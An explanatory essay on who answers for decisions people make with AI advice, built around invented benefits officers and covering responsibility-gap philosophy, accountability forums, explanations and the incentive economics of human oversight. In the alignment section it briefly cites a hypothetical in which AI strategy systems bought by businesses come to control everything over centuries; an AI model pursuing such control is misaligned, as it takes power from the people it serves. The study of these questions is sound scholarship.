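# Holding people accountable for decisions they make with AI

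## What it means to answer for a decision made with AI

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes or signs after an AI system has supplied a score, a recommendation, a classification or a draft. Examples include a bank employee turning down a loan after reading a risk score, a doctor ordering a biopsy because software flagged a scan, and a judge signing a ruling that began as a chatbot's draft. These decisions affect other people, who may later want to know the reasons for them. Lawyers, philosophers and scholars of public administration have long studied how people answer for decisions that affect others. AI complicates that accountability because part of the reasoning, sometimes most of it, took place in a system that cannot be summoned to court or disciplined by an employer.

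A decision made with AI usually involves four parties. The decision-maker is the individual who makes or signs the decision. The deploying organisation is the employer or public body that gave the decision-maker the AI system. The developer built or supplied the system. The affected person is the one the outcome falls on. One party can fill two of these roles. A bank may build its own scoring model, and a lawyer in solo practice who pays for a chatbot is both decision-maker and deploying organisation.

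### The benefits officer

In an invented case, a benefits officer at a government agency that pays disability benefit uses an AI system the agency bought from a software company. The system marks some claims as probably ineligible. The officer opens a marked claim, looks at it and stops the payment. She handles 60 marked claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves eight minutes for each if she takes no breaks. In that time she has to find the relevant evidence, compare it with the rules and decide. Eight minutes is very little time for a long psychiatric history, though it may be plenty for a claim that someone filed twice by accident.

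The officer is fictional, but her setting is fairly ordinary. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 17 AI uses at the US Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing, just over half of the uses the agency reported.

She also clearly meets the definition, since she can look at the claim and refuse to stop the payment. Other workers fit it less clearly. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI in three fields, found that workers' needs differed according to whether a system supported their decision, made a decision that they then had to explain, or directed their work. An employee who explains a machine's refusal to a customer has made no decision, though the customer may well blame her for it.

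A single hiring process can include both AI-assisted human decisions and automated ones. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) models a recruitment process in which an AI system ranks the applicants, a selection meeting draws up a shortlist and a hiring manager makes the final choice. In the most automated version, applicants below a threshold are rejected before any human sees them. The manager's choice among the rest is an AI-assisted decision that involves real human judgement. The earlier rejections are hardly her decision, because she never saw those applicants' names. An inquiry into them has to start with whoever chose the threshold.

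### How often people decide this way

Good figures on how many people make decisions with AI are scarce, because most surveys count any use of AI at work, including drafting emails. ITIF's *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), for instance, reports on 3,335 public servants in ten countries, but the share who use AI to decide claims could be far below 70 percent.

*3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey by ResumeTemplates.com of 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees. Of these, 59 percent said they use AI to help decide whom to lay off, and 43 percent said they at least occasionally let AI make such a decision with no human review. The headline is misleading because everyone in the sample already used AI for decisions about their staff, so the 59 percent does not describe managers in general.

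Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, an older survey with a better base, found in July 2025 that six in ten of 1,342 US managers relied on AI for decisions about their staff. Of those, 66 percent used it for layoffs, which is about 40 percent of all the managers surveyed. Both surveys come from résumé firms and rely on what managers chose to report, so their figures deserve some suspicion, but even if the true figures were half as large, the practice would be common. In the 2026 survey, 91 percent of the managers also said they would override an AI layoff recommendation they disagreed with, but this protects staff only if managers look at the recommendation first.

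Judges report using AI in decisions much less. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges and received 112 replies. More than 60 percent of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 4.5 percent (five of 110) said they used AI to inform decisions and 1.8 percent (two of 110) to make them. Yet 30 percent used AI for legal research, and research that finds one precedent but misses another can determine the outcome of a case as much as a recommendation can. Some of those judges may be making AI-assisted decisions without thinking of them that way.

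The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72 percent of US physicians used at least one AI application in their practice, most often to summarize research. Seventeen percent used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the officer stopped a payment to someone who was entitled to it. The question "Who is responsible?" has several correct answers, because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) separates four of them, drawing on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

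Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. The system's mark and the officer's decision are both causes of the missed payment. Role responsibility means having the duties that come with a position. The officer's job requires her to check the claim against the rules before she stops a payment. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. The officer deserves blame if she saw a doctor's letter that contradicted the mark and stopped the payment anyway to keep up with her queue. Legal liability means that a person or organization can be made to pay compensation, placed under a legal order or punished. A tribunal might order the agency to pay the claimant what it withheld.

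Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six senses of responsibility rather than four. Whatever the count, a party can be responsible in one sense but not in another. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same four senses to safety-critical systems, treats a causal contribution as generally necessary for moral responsibility but never sufficient, and notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having caused anything. So the agency may owe the claimant money even if nobody who works there did anything blameworthy. An AI system can be a cause, but on the view in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* it cannot be morally or legally responsible. Saying "the AI got it wrong" therefore identifies a cause but leaves open who had a duty, who is to blame and who is liable.

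Blame is the hardest of these to settle. Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if she had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the knowledge requirement to the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects a Black woman's application for a management post. If he rejects her because of her race and gender, he is plainly to blame. If he follows a recommendation without knowing that it was based on her race, he may be responsible for rejecting her application but not for discriminating against her. The benefits officer could be in the same position. She certainly stopped the payment, but if the system had learned to rate claims from certain postcodes as suspicious, it is much less clear that she penalised the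 claimant for his address. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

Baum and colleagues give a practical reason for requiring a person to answer for each particular decision: someone who can expect blame for a bad decision has a motive to take care over it. They argue that blaming whoever built or deployed the system instead would not be enough, because there may be nobody to blame if the system's fault was unforeseen, and because many users could apply the system carelessly without consequences for themselves if only the developer were answerable.

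### Accountability as a relation

Deserving blame is different from having to face somebody. A guilty official may never have to explain herself, and a blameless one may spend a long morning in front of a tribunal. Having to face somebody is what scholars of public administration study under the name of accountability. (Usage varies. Baum and colleagues use the same word for blameworthiness itself.)

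*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007), an article about European Union institutions, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their actions to the forum. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

This definition requires an obligation, so a statement that an official gives only when it suits her does not count. It also requires a forum, so transparency is not enough. An agency can publish the error rate of its AI system on its website without anyone being assigned to examine it. Consequences must be possible, but they need not occur. Bovens preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still secure redress for people, and partly because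 forums sometimes approve of what they find and reward it. He also treated accountability as retrospective, though he added that people who expect questions tend to adjust their conduct beforehand.

The benefits officer answers to several forums at once. Her team leader can question her, and so can a tribunal if the claimant appeals, or an auditor who reviews the agency's spending. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes, since each forum applies its own standard. The tribunal will care whether the stop was lawful, while the team leader may care whether she got through her 60 claims. If she spends forty minutes on a difficult file, she does well by the tribunal's standard but uses up the time for four other claims.

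Forums have the opposite difficulty, which Bovens called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that an outsider struggles to work out who did what. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the official at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens thought the individual approach the most adequate morally, and gave the example of a medical disciplinary tribunal, which tries to establish how far one doctor's performance met professional standards. AI adds more contributors, because the benefits officer now relies on the engineers who trained the system and the manager who decided how suspicious a claim must look before the system marks it. To judge each person by their own contribution, a forum needs facts that an ordinary case file may not contain.

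### Legible responsibility

Responsibility for a decision is clear when an outsider can establish who made it, on what basis, and what power they had to decide otherwise.

In the benefits office, it looks easy to tell whose decision it was, because the officer's name is on it. It would be harder if the agency's software stopped every flagged payment unless an officer objected in time. Some laws and contracts settle such cases with attribution rules, which specify in advance who counts as having made the decision.

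The basis of the decision is harder to see. Suppose two officers send claimants identical letters saying that their payments have ended after a review. One officer read the medical evidence and agreed with the mark, while the other read only the mark. A claimant cannot tell which officer decided his case, and neither can a tribunal unless the agency keeps a decision log, a record made at the time of what the system supplied and what the officer did with it. Asking whether the officer used AI would not help, since both did. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) makes the same point about policies based on whether AI was used. A peer reviewer who works out a review herself and has AI polish the wording still understands the judgement and can defend it. The paper warns against "unowned judgment", an AI-shaped evaluation or decision that enters consequential work when no accountable person can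 answer for it.

Whether the officer could have decided otherwise depends on facts that her signature doesn't show, such as whether she could open the medical file, whether she needed her manager's permission to leave a marked claim in payment, and whether eight minutes were enough for this claim. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that companies building the most advanced AI systems record similar facts before they act on a major decision: who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. According to the paper, this record is meant to keep committees from obscuring how decisions were made, but it also warns against blaming one named person for the failure of a whole institution. The same caution applies to the benefits office, where a truthful account of the officer's working day might show that the fault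 lies with whoever set the quota rather than with her.

Even an officer who wants to be truthful may find it hard to say how much of the judgement was her own, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that people do this even when other information contradicts the recommendation. The bias leads people to act on wrong recommendations and to miss problems the system did not flag. Carelessness is only part of the explanation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, reports the bias in experts as well as novices and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

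People sometimes catch the AI's error. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study based on interviews in the UK public sector, one participant described a social worker who had the AI assistant Copilot summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she found that it "called out something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker had not noticed, the client might not have received the right care plan. The plan would still have carried her name, and nothing in it would have shown that she had not checked the summary.

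## Whether AI advice leaves a gap in responsibility

The best-known argument that AI leaves a gap in responsibility comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which claimed that learning machines cause harms for which society cannot justly blame anyone. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

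Matthias began with ordinary objects, such as a candle. If a man uses one properly and burns down his house, people hold him responsible, but if it explodes, they hold the manufacturer responsible. In both cases, whoever had control is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle normally does, and exploding is not part of it. With a more complicated machine, the operator learns from the manual what to expect, so she can decide how to use it.

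A manual cannot fully describe the behavior of a machine that keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagined an office elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator's program had changed in use. Neural networks are even harder to predict. What they have learned is spread over numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so engineers can only run test cases and look at the output.

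The reasoning comes down to three steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
2. When a learning system makes a particular error, nobody controlled that error or could have foreseen it.
3. So nobody is responsible for that error.

Matthias's conditions for the first step are demanding. The person must know the particular facts surrounding her action, be free to decide, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

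In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom a court should try. The programmers could neither predict nor control the choice, and they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not pick the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to answer for what they do. He concluded that using the weapons would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for the deaths.

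### When a person signs the decision

Matthias's elevator and Sparrow's aircraft act without anyone's approval. The benefits officer's system only marks claims, and a payment continues unless she stops it. That makes the second step of the argument much harder to defend. Perhaps nobody controlled whether the system marked the claim, but the claimant lost his money because the officer stopped his payment, which was a decision within her control.

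Both philosophers anticipated this reply. Matthias discussed a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images and considered in a footnote whether a human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismissed the idea because the machine was meant for places that had no expert, and anyone who could supply an expert would not need the machine. His objection is much weaker now because hospitals and agencies give AI systems to staff who can do the work themselves. Sparrow conceded that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he expected armies to abandon this practice as combat became too fast for people.

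So there can be a gap in responsibility in the benefits office only if the officer had no real control over the decision or could not have known it was wrong. Suppose three officers, Ruth, Maya and Joan, each stopped a payment to someone entitled to it after the system wrongly flagged the claim.

Ruth could have checked the file, but she read the mark and stopped the payment. The file held a recent doctor's letter that settled the matter, and eight minutes was ample time to find it. She was ignorant of the letter only because she did not look. She could not have foreseen this particular error, but that does not excuse her. If one mark in ten is wrong, her 60 claims contain about six wrong marks on an average day. Her job requires her to open the files because she cannot otherwise tell which six are wrong.

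Matthias thought statistics of this kind were useless for settling responsibility. Even if 97 percent of elevators run very close to their best performance, he wrote, that is no guarantee against errors. He is right that there is no guarantee, but people often blame each other for careless risks without asking whether anyone foresaw the exact harm. For example, they blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though the driver does not know which child will step into the road.

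Maya read the whole file and still could not see the mistake. The file included an earnings record showing that the claimant had a full-time job, but the record belonged to another man with the same name and date of birth. The system had merged the two men's files before she opened them. Any careful officer would have stopped the payment. Maya had control over that decision, but she had no reason to suspect the record, so it would be unfair to blame her for the mistake. It would be equally unfair if a human clerk had merged the files. Baum and colleagues mention a related case, in which the system and the person each have half of the relevant information. The system's recommendation is the best one given its half. The person knows something that would show the recommendation to be terrible, but she can't see enough of the system's information to realize this. The researchers also think it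 seems wrong to hold her responsible for the bad decision.

Joan had no way of checking. Her screen shows only a name, a mark and two buttons, and she cannot open the database that holds the medical evidence. Matthias's argument applies most strongly to her case. He thought that people cannot supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over them, and Joan can press either button but has no facts to help her choose. Sparrow described a fighter pilot in much the same position, who decides whether to fire by looking at icons that an AI system has used to label each aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow doubted that the fact that the pilot makes the final decision settles who is responsible if the labels are wrong.

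Joan may still have done something wrong. If the letter she signed tells the claimant that his payment ended "after a review", it is false, and she knew that. She could also have complained to her manager about the screen. These are real failings, but they are smaller than the one a claimant would suspect from seeing her name on the letter. (How much information, time and authority a reviewer needs before her control is meaningful is a large question in its own right.)

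### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

Joan did not design her screen. Somebody at the agency decided that officers did not need the medical evidence, and an inquiry could examine that decision instead of hers.

Philosophers call this tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits a cyclist, but he is to blame because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. To trace the harm in Joan's case, an inquiry has to find the earlier choice that left her unable to check, establish that whoever made it was free to choose differently, and ask whether that person could have foreseen this kind of harm, though not necessarily the exact error. The harm could be traced to a manager who cut off access to the files to save time, because anyone can foresee that officers who see no evidence will pass on wrong marks.

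Tracing also applies to individual decision-makers. Suppose that Ruth opened every file in January, found the marks nearly always right, and stopped opening files in March. By October, her failure to check may be so close to automatic that she hardly notices it, but in March she chose to rely on the system, knowing what her job required.

Sparrow considered a version of tracing for weapons. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and she is responsible if it does. Sparrow thought this might be fair for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He rejected it for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer would then answer for decisions she did not control. The benefits agency can make little use of this argument, even if it holds for future weapons, because a system that marks claims is much closer to artillery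 than to the aircraft Sparrow imagined. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of his own day were also closer to artillery.

A subtler problem with tracing is that it changes what the person is responsible for. Matthias granted that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he rightly called this "a different point". Joan's manager is to blame for exposing thousands of claimants to a risk, and he may never have heard of the man whose payment stopped. That is probably enough to justify discipline or compensation, but it is less satisfying to a claimant who wants to know why someone judged him ineligible, when no one made that judgment.

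Tracing can also fail. Baum and colleagues point out that if nobody could foresee a system's discrimination, perhaps nobody is even indirectly responsible for it. The agency might have tested its system on thousands of old claims, given officers the full files, and still missed a fault that appeared only after a hospital changed the layout of its reports. If the fault also distorted the files in a way that fooled a careful officer like Maya, the claimant would have lost his money even though everyone involved took reasonable care. If a responsibility gap exists in AI-assisted decisions, it is in cases like this one, which are much rarer than the original argument suggests.

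### Philosophers who deny the gap or accept it

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts those who have replied to Matthias into people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who think they exist but aren't much concerned, and people who think they exist and worry about them.

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that AI leaves no such gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible and dynamic process that can accommodate new technology. He therefore rejects both the pessimists who want a moratorium on AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. The benefits office example gives this some support. People already know how to judge someone who relied on a bad reference book or a careless colleague, and they would judge Ruth and Maya in mostly the same way. Joan's case is harder for Tigard to explain, because flexible practices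 of blame could lead people to blame her just as easily as her manager.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the argument's premise that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. On his account, control depends on whether the outcome tracks the commander's orders, so a commander can have it without choosing each target. He takes this as a step towards showing that superiors in general can be morally responsible for what happens under them. If the account applies to a commander who is miles from the weapon, it applies more easily to a manager who can switch off the marking system whenever he likes. It does less to show that the manager could foresee a particular fault, and the hardest cases concern foresight.

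Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there is no gap in responsibility. In their view, some harms are blameless, and for the rest, designers, manufacturers or regulators deserve indirect blame. They think what matters is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. This seems the right way to think about the hospital reports. When everyone took reasonable care, no one deserves blame, although the agency still owes the claimant his money.

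Other philosophers admit that gaps exist but doubt that they matter much. Simpson and Müller (2016) observed that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would likewise accept AI if it lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person to a minimum, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), agree that some gaps are acceptable but find the comparison close to question-begging, because it assumes that people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. A manager deciding how many wrong marks are tolerable has much less to go on than an engineer deciding how much weight a bridge should bear.

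In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne says Peter Königs holds that autonomous robots produce responsibility gaps that need not be a problem. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, makes no sense if it bothers nobody. They disagree partly about what the word "gap" should mean. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the present concept defective and proposing to replace it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

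Unlike the other critics, John Danaher thinks some gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he starts from the fact that people often face choices in which moral considerations conflict. An official with one emergency flat and two homeless families will wrong somebody whatever she does, and she may feel guilty for years. If a machine makes the choice, nobody has to carry that guilt. The argument is attractive where the options really are equally bad, but it doesn't apply to the benefits officer, whose question has a right answer that she could often find in the file. A gap there would relieve her of work she ought to do. Even in the housing case, somebody has to decide that the choice is tragic enough to hand over, and it would be odd not to hold that person responsible for that decision.

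### Gaps in explanation and in care

Nearly all of this dispute concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the lack of anyone to blame a culpability gap, which they distinguish from three other responsibility gaps. They argue that it predates AI, because the problem of many hands already caused it in large bureaucracies and companies.

A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot tell her patient the reasons for it. A public accountability gap opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. One cause is that discretion has moved from the case workers whom citizens used to meet to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whose choices are hard for the public to scrutinise. An active responsibility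 gap, which concerns the future rather than the past, opens when people who design or use AI are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention soldiers who know the law but use a new AI weapon illegally, because they had too little training or could not resist pressure from their superiors.

These and blame can each occur without the other. Ruth is clearly to blame, so there is no culpability gap, but she can't tell the claimant why he seemed ineligible, because she never formed a view of her own. Maya is blameless and can explain her decision line by line. If the agency's director announced that he would take the blame for every wrongly stopped payment, claimants would always have someone to be angry with, but they would know no more about why their money had stopped, and Joan would still be pressing buttons without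 any evidence.

### Whether explanations restore responsibility

If Joan is excused because she lacks knowledge, an obvious remedy is to tell her why the system marked the claim. Baum and colleagues defend a version of this, arguing that the person who decides a case can bear responsibility for the decision only if she has an explanation of the system's recommendation. They think the most useful explanations give the kind of reasons one person might give another for a decision.

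They support this with cases in which the person and the system disagree. Suppose an officer thinks a claim is sound but the system has flagged it. Without an explanation, she can't tell whether the system has detected something she missed or made a mistake, so she has to defer to it or override it blindly. If the stated reason is "no medical evidence since last year" and she has a doctor's letter from last month, she knows the flag is mistaken and can say why. If the reason is a job the claimant didn't declare, she knows what to look into. Either way, the decision becomes hers in a way it wasn't before, and she can fairly take the blame if she gets it wrong.

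Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, fear that post-hoc explanations could do the opposite. A separate technique produces these explanations after the system has given its output. They might name the feature that most influenced a result, or describe a change that would have led to a different one. Lima and colleagues contrast them with transparent models, such as simple linear regressions, whose calculations a person can follow from start to finish.

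Lima and colleagues think such explanations can wrongly shift blame to the system or to the person affected by its decision. People tend to blame someone for acting on bad reasons, so a system that appears to offer reasons can seem to deserve blame itself, which draws attention away from the developer. They cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Explanations can also make the affected person seem at fault. A letter might tell a claimant that his payment would have continued if he had returned a form by 3 March. If the form never reached him, or if the explanation was inaccurate and returning the form would have made no difference, the letter gives him no control over the outcome but makes him look responsible for it. Developers who want to avoid blame could exploit both effects.

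The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Baum and colleagues ask what would make an official deserve blame, while Lima and colleagues ask whom people will blame. An explanation could make the official responsible and still lead the public to blame the software. The evidence that explanations have this effect on the public is indirect. The bail research shows that people blame AI systems, but they might do so with or without explanations, and Lima and colleagues do not claim that explainability alone creates the blame. Their warning about affected people rests mostly on argument.

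The disagreement shows that Baum and colleagues' proposal depends on two conditions. The explanation has to reach someone with the power to act on it, usually the officer rather than the claimant. It also has to be accurate. A convincing but false reason would have satisfied Maya, just as the false earnings record did. An inaccurate explanation could also lead an officer like Joan, who knows she is guessing, to believe wrongly that she has checked. Lima and colleagues recommend models that people can interpret directly, along with binding regulation to stop developers from escaping responsibility.

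### A gap or an excuse

The system got it wrong in all three officers' cases. That is part of a good excuse for Maya, but when Ruth says it, she is evading a question about why she left the file closed.

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for this kind of evasion, in which people place responsibility for a moral decision on something outside themselves, often an algorithm. She mainly had technology companies in mind, but the idea applies equally well to users. One example is anger at machines for "taking jobs" when employers chose to replace their staff. Moral outsourcing differs from a responsibility gap because the person blaming the machine had control and could have known better.

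To tell the two apart, an investigator has to ask what the decision-maker could have found out, what she could have done about it, and who limited what she could do. The last question matters because an agency can blame Joan, whose name is on the letter, as conveniently as it can blame the software. Either choice protects the manager who took away her access to the files. He can't excuse himself by saying that nobody in the office could have known about the error, because he was the one who kept them from knowing.

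## Aligning a model and aligning the incentives of its user

Ruth, the officer who stopped a payment, didn't open the file because doing so would have taken time and leaving it closed was unlikely to have bad consequences for her. Baum and colleagues want people to answer for particular decisions partly because the prospect of blame gives them a motive to take care. Whether a better-behaved AI system would make this motive less important depends on what "better-behaved" means.

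*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) describes the alignment problem as the challenge of teaching AI systems to identify human objectives and pursue them in keeping with human values. It cites researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who suggested in 2021 that systems should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". People who call a model aligned may mean that it does what its user intends, reports accurately, or refuses harmful requests. A model can have any of these qualities even when its user has no reason to be careful.

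### What an aligned model leaves to its user

A model that does what its user intends can still help that user make careless decisions. Ruth wants to finish 60 claims by the end of the day. If she asks an AI assistant for a letter saying that a payment has ended "after a review", a model that follows her wishes will write it. The agency may instead want correct decisions. Boeglin calls the question of whose objectives a system should serve its "orientation". His example is a hotel-booking assistant, which should find the room that suits the traveller, not the one that earns the developer a higher commission. In the benefits office, the officer and the agency could both be considered the system's user, but the claimant could not.

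A model that reports accurately gives Ruth better information, but she is free to ignore it. Suppose her screen correctly shows that 4 percent of marks are wrong. A careful officer would take this as a reason to open the files, but Ruth could take it as a reason not to, since 96 percent of the marks are right.

A model that refuses harmful requests can stop some people who mean harm, but it has nothing to refuse in Ruth's case because she makes no harmful request. She presses a button that her job allows her to press, and her fault is that she did not read the file first.

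In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) asked whose values a bad outcome expresses. People often sort AI disasters into misuse, where the people involved wanted the bad outcome; misalignment, where the AI wanted it but its creators did not; and accidents, where nobody in power wanted it but it happened through error. Grace doubted that these categories help much with particular cases. She imagined Bob, whose struggling company will thrive if he buys an AI system that plans business strategy. He suspects that if businesses keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he probably buys one anyway. This sounds like misalignment because the eventual outcome satisfies the AI systems' strange values. It also sounds like misuse because the outcome happens only if people like Bob knowingly choose it, and legislators may have left him that choice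 by accident. Grace concluded that when an outcome results from several parties' choices, it may not make sense to attribute it to one party's values.

A wrongly stopped disability payment is a much smaller matter, and it can happen even if the marking system has no values of its own, but Grace's point still applies. Nobody wanted the claimant to lose his money. The agency wanted quick reviews, Ruth wanted to get through her queue, and the system marked a claim that looked like ineligible ones. Changing the system's goals would not change the agency's choice or Ruth's.

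### What a check is worth, and to whom

Ruth's interests can differ greatly from the claimant's. In an invented example, 4 percent of the system's marks are wrong, and a wrongful cut costs the claimant €6,000. Checking a claim catches every error and costs Ruth €5 in effort. The check is therefore worth €240 to the claimant (4 percent of €6,000), which is 48 times what it costs Ruth.

Ruth risks a penalty of €500, perhaps a lost bonus, if the agency traces the error to her, but she does not bear the €6,000 loss. Most errors are never traced, because many claimants do not appeal and the agency may have no record of whether she opened the file. If the agency traces 2 percent of errors, the check saves her an average of 4 percent of 2 percent of €500, or €0.40. She doesn't check, because checking would cost her €5.

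The agency could change this by tracing more errors. If it traced 25 percent of them, the check would be worth €5 to her, just enough to cover her effort. It could instead keep tracing 2 percent and raise the penalty to €6,250, but taking that much from one unlucky officer would be hard to defend when 49 others made the same mistake without consequences.

If the developer improves the system until only 1 percent of marks are wrong, the check is still worth €60 to the claimant, twelve times its cost. But Ruth would have enough reason to do it only if the agency traced every error.

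| Share of marks that are wrong | Value of a check to the claimant | Value to Ruth at 2% tracing | Tracing needed to cover her €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | €240 | €0.40 | 25% |
| 1% | €60 | €0.10 | 100% |
| 0.5% | €30 | €0.05 | Not possible with a €500 penalty |

In general, a self-interested officer checks only if the error rate times the share of errors traced times the penalty outweighs the effort of checking. The claimant's loss is not part of that calculation.

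Improving the system can leave claimants worse off. Suppose that before the improvement, 4 percent of marks were wrong and the agency traced 30 percent of errors. A check was then worth €6 to Ruth, so she opened every file and nobody wrongly lost a payment. After the improvement, a check is worth only €1.50 to her if the agency still traces 30 percent of errors. She stops checking, and the expected loss per marked claim rises from zero to €60. But if she never checked, the improvement cuts the expected loss from €240 to €60.

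The calculation treats Ruth as someone who cares only about herself, which is unfair to most benefits officers. If she gave the claimant's money one-fiftieth of the weight she gives her own, the check would be worth €5.20 to her and she would do it. At an error rate of 1 percent, the weight would have to be about one-twelfth. In an office that traces few errors, claimants therefore depend mostly on the officers' consciences, and the officers need to be more conscientious as the system becomes more accurate.

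Other assumptions matter too. Maya's careful check did not catch the error in her file, and real officers may not know how often the system is wrong. An officer may also expect less than the full penalty for an error traced to her, because following the recommendation may protect her from blame.

An accurate system could help by showing which marks are doubtful. If it correctly reports a 20 percent chance of error on ten of Ruth's 60 claims, the agency would need to trace only 5 percent of the errors on those ten to make checking them worthwhile for her. If the agency traces only 2 percent, though, checking even a doubtful claim is worth just €2 to her.

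### How better AI can reduce effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies the same problem from the employer's side. In the model, an employer decides whether a worker or an AI system has the final say over which project to carry out. The AI's quality is the probability that it finds the best project for the employer. The worker can also investigate the projects, and her chance of success depends on how hard she tries.

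Effort benefits the worker only when it changes the outcome. If the AI makes the final decision, her findings matter only when the AI has found nothing. She keeps working until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where E is the AI's chance of success and b is what she gains from the project she likes best. If she makes the final decision, she works until that cost equals (1 − Eβ)b, where β is the fraction of b she would still get from the project the employer likes best. Since β is at most 1, she tries at least as hard when she decides as when the AI does. In both cases her effort falls as E rises.

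In the simplest version of the model, the worker and the employer want the same thing, and an unaided worker always succeeds. An AI that succeeds half the time reduces her effort by half, so she corrects only half of its failures and together they succeed 75 percent of the time. If the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time, together they succeed 91 percent of the time. The worker does worse with any imperfect AI than with none. Real workers make mistakes on their own, so the model exaggerates the problem, but it shows how reduced effort can cancel out the benefit of better technology.

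Athey and colleagues concluded that an employer may sometimes do best with an AI that is less reliable than the best one available. The employer may even prefer a biased AI whose recommendations the worker dislikes, because she will work harder to avoid them. They call such a system "antagonistic AI". A more reliable AI is better for the employer if reliability barely affects the worker's effort, or if her interests are so far from the employer's that her effort is worth little. Deliberately making the system worse would be a poor policy for a benefits agency, because claimants would suffer whenever an officer missed one of the extra errors, and they never agreed to the arrangement.

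Making people want to check is a more attractive solution, but it can be expensive. The more reliable the AI, the more it costs to motivate people to oversee it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If a worker's pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain her effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated rules might slow this growth, but no rule based only on accuracy can prevent it.

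Suppose the benefits agency could verify every decision and paid Ruth for each correct one. If 4 percent of the system's marks were wrong, the reward would have to reach €125 per claim to make checking worth her while. At 1 percent it would have to reach €500, far more than the €60 the check is worth to the claimant. Most of that money would go to claims the system had already marked correctly.

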